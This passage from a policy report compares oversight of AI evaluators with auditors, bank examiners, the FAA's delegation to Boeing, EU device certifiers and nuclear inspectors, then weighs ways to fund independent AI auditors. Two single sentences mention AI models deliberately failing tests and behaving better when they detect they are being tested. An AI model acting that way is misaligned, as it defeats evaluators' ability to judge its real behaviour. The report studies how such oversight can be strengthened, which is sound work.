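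The SEC may also take over more of the job of punishing auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) infers this from a new SEC enforcement group, though the SEC has not announced it. The PCAOB must keep its cases secret until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, observed that accounting firms therefore prolong them.

George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, suspects that the new leadership has already softened the inspections. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True* (2026), he calculates that if earlier improvements had continued at the same pace, the Big Four's deficiency rate for 2025 would have been 14% to 17%, rather than the actual 8%. The chance that the rate would fall so far from 2024 by luck alone was about 1 in 14,000. The four reports were also dated up to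 nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer thinks the most likely explanation is that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings. One law firm had told auditors there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings.

Kramer acknowledges that this is speculation. The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether the cause was better audits, different sampling or softer findings. EY, whose rate fell the most, credits a $1 billion investment in staff and technology. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) also reported Botic saying, before the new members arrived, that early results for the largest firms showed rates falling again. The doubt is hard to settle because the law keeps draft reports and firms' objections secret. The PCAOB's chair,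 the chair's chief of staff and Hohl add to it because they all used to work at EY, and neither body has said whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB, whose standards would need government approval. This would give officials the same kind of influence over AI auditors that the SEC has over the PCAOB.

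### What examiners inside banks can do

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keep resident examiners at the largest banks. By law, an OCC examiner can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank can share its confidential legal advice with examiners without losing the right to withhold it from others. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime.

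Examiners can tell a bank to fix a problem by a certain date. If the bank doesn't, their agency can fine it, remove its executives or order it to stop a practice. In 2018, for example, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it repaired its controls, and kept the limit in place for seven years.

The agencies move lead examiners to another bank, typically after about five years, so that they don't become too loyal to one. A senior examiner must also wait a year before accepting a job at a bank they recently examined. Congress added that rule in 2004, after the OCC's lead examiner at Riggs Bank went to work there.

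### Deference at the New York Fed

Legal powers did not stop examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from deferring to the banks they supervised. In 2009, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers before the financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described employees who were afraid to contradict their superiors and who weakened their findings by seeking too much agreement. It also described supervisors who deferred to the banks and followed up problems too gently. One employee reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

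Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up. In late 2011, the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and placed her at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the New York Fed dismissed her after about seven months.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. In one, supervisors discussed a deal in which Goldman temporarily took over shares belonging to Santander, a Spanish bank that needed to look better capitalised. The senior supervisor at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady". After the team politely questioned Goldman about it, a colleague worried that seeming too critical would discourage the bank from disclosing such things in future.

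The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding who was right about Goldman's policy. But the colleague's worry is still striking, because Goldman was legally required to answer the examiners' questions. METR has no such right, and it has admitted to similar worries about its access to AI companies.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners failed in a different way at Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, and it invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

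The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that examiners had noticed many of the bank's problems. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In late 2022, supervisors were preparing to lower its rating for managing interest-rate risk, but the bank collapsed before they finished.

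The review blamed the bank's managers first. It also blamed supervisors for not forcing them to act, and a Federal Reserve policy change that left staff feeling pressure to gather more evidence before objecting. Randal Quarles, who was in charge of supervision at the time, disputed the last point. Examiners who wait for proof may act too late when a company is tripling in size. This risk may be greater for AI evaluators, because the most capable models are improving faster than any bank grows.

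### How embedded AI evaluators compare

| | Resident bank examiners | Embedded AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Federal law | A contract with the company |
| Access | All the bank's affairs | Whatever the contract allows |
| Confidential legal advice | Included | Excluded, in METR's case |
| If the company obstructs them | It may be a crime | They can complain publicly, within the contract's limits |
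| Power to order repairs | Yes, through their agency | None |
| Reports | Secret, though most formal orders are public | Usually public, with redactions |
| Time limit on one company | About five years for lead examiners | No general rule |
| Ban on joining the company | One year for senior examiners | No general rule |
| Who pays them | The agency, from its own income and fees on banks | Donors, or the company itself |

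The largest difference between bank examiners and AI evaluators is legal authority. If an examiner asks for records, the bank has to produce them, and an employee who lies about whether they exist risks prosecution. If an AI company tells an evaluator that records don't exist, the evaluator can look elsewhere or tell the public that information was missing. A bank also can't pick a friendlier examiner for the next year, whereas an AI company can let an evaluator's contract lapse.

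Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company's programme aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding and its own. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had closed much of the same gap with the bank and had the power to act, but didn't use it in time. Even if embedded AI evaluators understood a model's dangers perfectly, they would still need someone else to make the company respond.

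AI evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners because they can publish their findings. Neither a bank nor its examiners may reveal what the examiners told it. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank couldn't have known about the 31 findings, and the public heard about the disagreement over Goldman only because Segarra had made secret recordings. The secrecy is meant to protect banks, since news of a bad rating could start a run. AI companies have trade secrets to protect, but a critical report on a model wouldn't cause a run, so there is less reason to keep its conclusions secret.

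### What depends on accounting standards

Many of these arrangements would work without agreed technical standards for measuring whether a model is safe. A legislature can decide who hires the auditor, ban side businesses, impose a levy, require a cooling-off period and give examiners a right to see records.

A PCAOB inspector can call an audit deficient because detailed standards describe the evidence an auditor needs. To check how much cash a company has, for instance, an auditor can ask the bank directly. No outside party can confirm that an AI model has no hidden aims, and there is no standard for how much testing would be enough. Without a shared standard, an overseer couldn't publish meaningful deficiency rates for AI auditors or compare one auditor with another. Courts would also find it harder to decide whether an auditor had been negligent, and a new lead auditor would have to learn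 the previous one's methods as well as the company.

Some areas of AI have fewer standards than others. Audits of governance and security are easier to staff than tests of models, and they can borrow more from existing methods. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, add that the conclusions of these audits stay valid for longer. Tests of models go out of date quickly because developers release major new models so often, about every 110 days even in 2024. An overseer like the PCAOB could therefore start with governance and security.

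Audits done to settled standards also leave some dangers out of their conclusions. KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank's accounts a clean opinion on 24 February 2023, two weeks before the bank failed. The notes to those accounts disclosed that bonds the bank planned to hold until they matured were worth about $15 billion less than their stated value, a gap nearly as large as its shareholders' equity. Accounting rules allowed the bank to leave that loss out of its profits. A standard for AI audits could have a similar weakness if it required auditors to check only whether a company had followed its own safety framework.

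## What happened when aviation, medical-device and nuclear regulators relied on industry expertise?

A regulator with strong legal powers can still fail if it doesn't understand what it regulates. The people who know most about an aircraft, an implant or a reactor usually work for the company that makes or runs it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deals with this by letting manufacturers' employees do much of its checking. The European Union relies on private firms to certify medical devices, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

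### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA must approve the design of a new airliner before American airlines can fly it. For more than 50 years, it has delegated some of this work to manufacturers' employees because it can't employ enough engineers to check everything. In 2005, it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which lets an authorised company appoint some of its own engineers to check its designs against the FAA's rules. These engineers represent the FAA, but the manufacturer pays and supervises them.

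Before the ODA programme, each designee dealt directly with an FAA contact. Under ODA, Boeing's managers handled most of the communication. This saved the FAA time but made it harder for a worried engineer to reach the regulator.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes an FAA office of about 45 people overseeing some 1,500 Boeing designees. Only 24 of them were FAA engineers, about one for every 60 designees. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

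For years, this seemed to work well. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in total. The committee's staff think this record made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

### What the FAA didn't know about the 737 MAX

Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model when it designed the 737 MAX, which updated a 1960s aircraft by adding larger engines. The engines affected the plane's stability, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

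The FAA was supposed to delegate low-risk work to Boeing and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013, it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included safety documents about MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, that the FAA had originally kept.

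Some Boeing designees knew about problems that the FAA didn't. In 2013, one agreed to a plan to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because that could lead to more certification work and pilot training. In 2016, another raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which later contributed to the crashes. Nobody passed these concerns to the FAA, and no rule required it. In a Boeing simulator test, one of the company's pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, while federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four.

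Pressure from managers may explain some of the silence. In a November 2016 Boeing survey of designees, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA also lacked the expertise to find the problem itself. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries found that the office overseeing Boeing had two technical staff for each aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with limited experience. The panel thought that if FAA specialists had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have seen that it could overpower the other flight controls.

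*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 review by the Transportation Department's inspector general, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for certifying the 737 MAX. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An auditor who checked only whether the process had been followed, as the Illinois law requires of AI auditors, could have passed the plane.

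More experts would have only partly solved the problem, because FAA managers sometimes overruled the ones they had. The House committee's staff found that managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

### Did the 2020 reform work?

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve each new designee and assign FAA advisers whom designees can consult. Before the agency delegates work on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and a manager who interferes with a designee's work can be fined.

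The law also required an expert panel to review the programme. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, according to its report, the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Boeing had reorganised the unit to protect designees, but the panel found that the structure still allowed retaliation, including through decisions about pay (CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024)). The unit was also losing experienced staff. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

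In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Accident investigators blamed Boeing's manufacturing lapses and ineffective FAA inspections and audits (MPR News, 2025). In the months around the accident, a designee found that a MAX didn't meet the standards, but a Boeing employee pressed the designee to approve it so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

The fines for such conduct are small compared with Boeing's gross profit, which was nearly $20 billion in 2018. In 2020, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million because managers had harassed designees and threatened to replace them, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020). In 2025, the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine for the more recent pressure and hundreds of quality violations, and said this was the most the law allowed.

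The FAA's strongest penalty was to take back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each finished plane. It did this for Boeing's MAX in 2019 and 787 in 2022. DOT OIG (2024) criticised the FAA for having no criteria for returning this authority. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks, and the FAA found similar production quality whoever did the checking. In July 2026, it returned the task to Boeing for all MAX and 787 planes (FAA, 2026).

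The comparison was a sensible way to test whether delegation lowered standards, and few regulators have tried anything like it. But Boeing knew the FAA was watching, and the FAA's announcement gave no figures. The comparison also covered inspections of finished planes, whereas the MCAS failure occurred during design approval. The FAA argues that delegation frees its inspectors to look for problems earlier in production. The inspector general is now reviewing how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the German trade report *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

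### The certifier that missed fake breast implants

In the EU, the maker of a riskier medical device, such as a pacemaker, hires a "notified body", usually a private company, to assess and certify it. National authorities approve and supervise these bodies but don't approve most devices themselves. The manufacturer can choose a notified body from anywhere in the EU and pays its fees.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland from 1997. For years, PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so staff had time to hide the evidence. It did not inspect the implants or PIP's business records, which could have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants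 it sold. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures. By then, as many as 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland argued that it had done what the rules required and that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules, they had to take every step necessary to find out.

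The court left the question of compensation mostly to national law, and judges disagreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one patient's claim in 2017, then ruled in 2020 that notified bodies could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court cleared it in 2015, and the country's highest court overturned that decision in 2018. The Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light. A certifier has little reason to risk upsetting a paying client when any penalty for negligence may come a decade later or not at all.

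### Stricter rules, fewer certifiers

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, closed many of these gaps. Notified bodies must make at least one surprise visit every five years and have more in-house clinical expertise. The same lead auditor generally can't audit a manufacturer for more than three years in a row. But manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. Every existing notified body had to reapply, and many gave up or waited years for approval.

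Europe had roughly 80 notified bodies for medical devices around the time of the scandal. Team-NB, the certifiers' own association, reports that only 18 had approval under the new rules in 2020 and 42 in 2023 (*Medical Device Survey 2025*, 2026), rising to 50 in 2024 (*Medical Device Survey 2024*, 2025). The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) counted 53 by early 2026, including those approved for diagnostic tests.

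Manufacturers had meanwhile submitted far more applications than these certifiers could handle: 28,489 by February 2025, when only 12,177 certificates had been issued, according to ECA Academy's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. Certifiers had rejected 650 applications, and about 15,700 were undecided or withdrawn. For certificates covering both a product and its manufacturer's quality system, 60% of certifiers took 13 to 18 months on average and 29% took 19 to 24 months (IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*).

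The shortage of certifiers was only part of the problem. Applications spent 58% of that time with the manufacturer, and incomplete paperwork was the most common reason for rejection. More than half of device companies in the EU have cut their product ranges because the new rules are complex, according to an EY study described in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. Patients probably lost some useful products, though some of those dropped may have been poor or unprofitable.

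The backlog is shrinking. The number of certificates doubled in 2024 and grew by about half in 2025, to 17,260 by Team-NB's count. But in 2023 the EU had to postpone its deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others, which allowed devices certified under the old, weaker rules to stay on sale for longer. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the system, including by ending the fixed five-year limit on certificates. The European Parliament and national governments have to agree to the changes.

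### Inspectors who work at the reactor

The NRC relies less on industry employees. It keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant site, and they normally move on after seven years at most. Federal rules give them immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The plant also can't tell its staff that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks it to. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had neither right when they visited PIP. Frontier AI companies have promised evaluators something like employee-level access, but the NRC's inspectors have both rights by law.

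Congress sets the NRC's budget, and the NRC recovers nearly all of it from the nuclear industry through hourly charges and annual fees of roughly $5 million per reactor. Like a company paying the PCAOB's levy, a plant can't withhold its fee after a critical inspection. But this funding doesn't protect the NRC from politicians. President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

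Permanent inspectors can still miss serious faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressurised water. Resident inspectors had been at the plant while the damage grew. The NRC had suspected cracks at plants of this type and wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but it let the owner wait until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced its decision to allow the delay. The owner later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case over misleading statements to the NRC.

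### Why rival power companies inspect each other

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies set up their own watchdog, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches operators at work, compares the plant with the best in the industry and grades it. INPO keeps the grades confidential but shares them with the industry's chief executives, which puts peer pressure on those whose plants are badly run.

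The companies have strong reasons to be strict, even though this arrangement looks like an industry marking its own work. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other". An accident at one plant could turn the public and Congress against all of them. Federal law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a major accident at any plant, up to about $166 million per reactor. Plants in different regions seldom compete for the same customers, so they lose little by sharing what they know.

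Peer pressure seems to have worked best when the NRC backed it. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its management was failing, and the company's top executives soon left.

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. Nobody can say how much of this improvement peer review caused, because regulation, ownership and technology changed as well. INPO keeps its reports from the public, which encourages staff to be frank with their peers but leaves outsiders dependent on the NRC to find out whether a plant is safe.

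### How much expertise does a regulator need?

Outsiders who know an industry's products well usually have ties to it, while those without ties have more to learn. Stein and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between independence and efficiency, but did not measure which industries' arrangements worked best.

The 737 MAX case suggests that regulators need a minimum level of expertise of their own. The FAA needed engineers who could recognise that the review of MCAS was too important to delegate, and who would have understood a designee's warning if one had reached them. It didn't need to know as much as Boeing about every part of the plane. Detecting PIP's fraud required less technical knowledge. A surprise visit and a check of the purchase records might have been enough.

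Delegation can also weaken the expertise a regulator needs to delegate safely. The regulator's engineers get out of practice when they stop doing detailed reviews, and a regulator with less work may not replace those who leave. The FAA has also had trouble keeping knowledgeable staff in maintenance oversight. The Independent's *US audit finds gaps in the FAA's oversight of United Airlines maintenance* reports that understaffed inspection offices had carried out fewer inspections and suffered an "overall loss of institutional knowledge".

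### Where AI differs

Aviation regulators already had established safety rules and experienced engineers of their own when they began delegating. Governments have much less of either for frontier AI, so they are relying on companies' expertise before they have enough of their own to check it. Like Boeing's designees, the internal teams that companies must form under the White House accord check their own employer's work. But no official approves the teams' members, and the accord doesn't forbid managers from interfering with them.

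AI also changes faster than aircraft do. An aircraft design may stay in production for decades, so a year's delay in approving it is tolerable. Many European medical-device certificates take at least 13 months. Even at the pace of 2024, an AI company could release three or four more models in that time. Approving each model separately would work only if the checks could be finished within weeks.

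AI auditors will have far fewer companies to check than Europe's medical-device certifiers, who faced tens of thousands of applications. The Illinois audit law will probably cover ten AI companies at most. Strict requirements for AI auditors could still cause a shortage, because so few people qualify.

Nuclear-style peer review would be harder to copy. Frontier AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see secrets valuable to OpenAI. A disaster at one company might bring strict regulation on all of them, but a smaller failure could send its customers to a rival. No law makes AI companies share the cost of each other's accidents.

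Evaluators of AI have one advantage over the FAA and the NRC. They can run many copies of a model through a simulated dangerous situation as often as their budget allows, at little risk to anyone, whereas nobody can repeatedly crash airliners to see how pilots respond. But a model, unlike an aircraft, may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use.

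## Which arrangements could make AI auditors better funded and more independent?

AI companies now choose most of their outside evaluators and decide what those evaluators can see. Researchers and legislators have suggested six main ways to change this: a private auditing profession with a public overseer, a pooled fund, auditors assigned by officials, competing state-licensed verifiers, compulsory insurance, and a government agency that does the audits itself.

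### A private profession with a public overseer

Brundage and colleagues want private firms and nonprofits to audit AI companies, much as accounting firms audit financial statements. The AI company would still hire its auditor, but on standard terms meant to stop it from shopping for a lenient one. An overseer like the PCAOB would accredit AI auditors and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. Several governments might each appoint some of the overseer's board members, so that none could control it alone.

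The auditor's access and independence would depend on the assurance level. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | Who audits | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, with limited internal information | One organisation or a small team that discloses its conflicts | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months; logs, internal documents and interviews across the company | Accredited auditors with cooling-off periods and several sources of income | $1 million or more |
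| 3 | Several years; all models, and authority to examine anything | Several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; unannounced inspections and checks on the computer chips | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

A level-two auditor should notice if a company reports only its best test results, but could miss a secret training run. A level-three auditor should find most major secret runs if the company keeps good enough records of its computing power.

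At any level, the lead auditor could not directly own shares in the company, and everyone else on the audit would have to disclose any they owned. People who had recently left the company could work on narrow technical questions but not lead the audit. Auditors would also have to avoid relying on one client. Other professions often limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, which would be hard to meet with so few frontier companies to audit.

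After a bad finding, the company could correct factual errors and take disputes to arbitration. Its board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count that against it. But the overseer would have power only over auditors, so it could not order an AI company to fix a fault.

The company still pays the auditor at the first two levels, which is an obvious weakness. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged this and wanted progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, but they recommended none because there is so little evidence on which works best. Their overseer would still make leniency riskier for the auditor. In the earlier worked example, inspections would raise the chance of exposure, and the threat of losing accreditation would increase what the auditor would lose if exposed.

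Assurance firms have called for similar rules. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could both keep their White House promise even if one's audit was much more rigorous than the other's. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless rivals.

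Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so accreditation rules could bring it business and keep competitors out. Its criticism of the accord is still correct. But established firms might write the rules to suit their own skills. An accreditation scheme based on ordinary security audits, for example, could exclude the researchers who know how to tell when a model is deliberately failing a test.

### Rules that evaluators wrote for themselves

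Evaluators have already agreed on some rules without an overseer. METR, Transluce, SecureBio, AVERI, RAND and three other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Under its voluntary standard, AEF-1, an evaluator's payment can't depend on its findings, and the company being evaluated can't control the evaluator. The evaluator chooses its own methods, discloses conflicts of interest and fills in a checklist.

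In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the checklist has serious gaps. One question is whether staff on the evaluation currently work for the company or a direct competitor, which misses people who left last month or have a job offer. The journal PNAS, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous four years. In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR answered "No" to the checklist question and separately disclosed one team member's job talks with the company.

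AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing medical guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

The Forum could fix these gaps by adding a few questions and a ban on control by competitors. It would be harder to stop a company from using future access to influence an evaluator, because AEF-1 gives evaluators no right to access. AEF-1 also provides no money. The September open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, but doesn't specify who should provide it.

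### A fund that AI companies pay into

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors and move them to another company after a fixed period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

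Like Gujarat's central pool for pollution auditors, the fund would stop a company from cutting its own auditor's income. But if contributions were voluntary, a company could leave after a damaging report, and the fund could do little to punish it. The fund also couldn't make a company open its records. Koivula and Tlaie say assessors must have enough access, but their plan relies on companies to grant it.

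A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the PCAOB, would solve the first problem. Access would still need a separate law.

### How many auditors would a levy pay for?

The number of auditors is

N = r × S × (1 − h) ÷ c

where r is the levy rate, S is the companies' combined spending on AI, h is the share of the levy that goes on other costs, and c is the yearly cost of one auditor.

If eight companies together spent $200 billion a year, the levy would raise $100 million at Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05%. If half of that went on computing power, security, repeat audits and a reserve, $50 million would be left for staff. AVERI's budget of about $464,000 per person is a reasonable guide to the cost of an auditor, including overheads. At that rate, the $50 million would pay for about 108 people, or about 13 for each company.

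| Combined AI spending | Levy income | Left for auditors | Auditors | Per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $50 million | $25 million | 54 | 7 |
| $200 billion | $100 million | $50 million | 108 | 13 |
| $400 billion | $200 million | $100 million | 215 | 27 |

Even the middle estimate is more than four times the size of METR's technical staff. The levy would also cover all eight level-three audits, which would total $40 million a year at a rough price of $5 million each. The companies would pay 50 cents for every $1,000 they spent on AI.

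The levy would have to cover rented computing power, or a developer that owns few data centres would pay very little. It would also need a rule against charging both the cloud company that builds a data centre and the AI company that rents it.

The levy would probably raise money before there were enough auditors to hire. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Hiring 108 of them would mostly take staff from existing evaluators. The levy could start at a lower rate, with much of its early income going to training. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting academics and graduate students, who have many of the necessary technical skills and might welcome the extra income.

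### Letting officials assign the auditor

A public body could choose the auditor even if private firms did the work, as in the Gujarat experiment. The international assurance standard ISAE 3000 already allows a regulator to commission an audit of another party, according to *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* by BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits.

For frontier AI, an official might take a list of accredited auditors, remove any with ties to the company and pick one of the rest at random. The auditor could serve for five years, long enough to learn the company's systems. The company would pay a set fee into a public account and be legally required to give the auditor access. The auditor would send its report to the official and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. If the auditor found a serious fault, the official could order the company to fix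 it and send the auditor back to check the fix.

Officials could use the list to exclude auditors they dislike. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials had distrusted the best-qualified evaluators because of their perceived ideology. Many of these evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slower AI development. An administration that distrusted them could leave METR off the list without criticising any of its findings.

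Published entry requirements, a right of appeal and an independent accreditation body to keep the list would each make this harder. Random selection then leaves officials little to decide, but it works poorly when the list is short. If only five auditors qualified and three had conflicts of interest, the company would know that one of the other two would get the job, and could try to win both over with offers of other work.

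### Competing verifiers with a state licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. As AI Frontiers explains, the government would set the safety outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. These regulators would compete with one another, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of them. A private regulator could pay more than a government agency and change its tests without waiting for new legislation. The government would hold the private regulators to account and could withdraw their licences.

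Other versions encourage companies to take part by giving them legal protection. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes Dean Ball's voluntary version, which would protect certified companies from certain lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*, Fathom prefers a weaker protection, in which courts would presume that a certified company had taken proper care unless the person suing proved otherwise. Connecticut is starting a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

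A company that failed verification would lose this protection, which could be worth far more than the verifier's fee. That gives the company a strong reason to improve, but also to find a lenient verifier. In most versions, the company both chooses and pays its verifier. If one verifier were more lenient than the rest, it could win most of the business, and the others might lower their standards to compete.

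Supporters reply that the government would revoke a lenient verifier's licence. This should work for common harms such as privacy breaches, because officials could count them and compare verifiers. It would work less well for rare disasters, because years might pass before one exposed a careless verifier.

Officials could instead repeat some of the verifiers' tests. But as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes, a model can respond differently to the same input, so getting a different result once wouldn't prove that the verifier had been careless. Officials would need to repeat a test enough times to rule out chance, and have enough expertise to interpret the results.

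Some people would rather not license auditors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the White House accord for letting companies choose any auditor, which it says avoids the usual problems of government licensing. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises. That would discourage companies from skipping audits, but not from hiring weak auditors.

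### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) has published an argument for requiring AI companies to buy liability insurance. An insurer would want an accurate audit because its own money would be at stake. It could choose and pay the auditor, and refuse to cover a company that withheld information.

Suppose a company must carry $10 billion of insurance, and its insurer puts the chance of a disaster that size at 1% a year. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $100 million a year. An auditor then finds a weak safeguard that doubles the risk, so the premium rises to $200 million until the company fixes it. The extra $100 million a year is 100 times the maximum penalty for a first violation of the Illinois audit law. An insurer that ignored the finding would charge only half of what it should expect to pay in claims.

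Insurers would struggle to know whether the chance is really 1%, because they have no past disasters to learn from. One might estimate 0.1% and another 3%, giving premiums of $10 million and $300 million. The company would choose the cheaper policy, so the most optimistic insurer would get the business. That insurer's managers might collect premiums and bonuses for many years before a disaster showed that they were wrong.

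Insurers are already wary of AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and cyber insurers never developed good ways to verify customers' security. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

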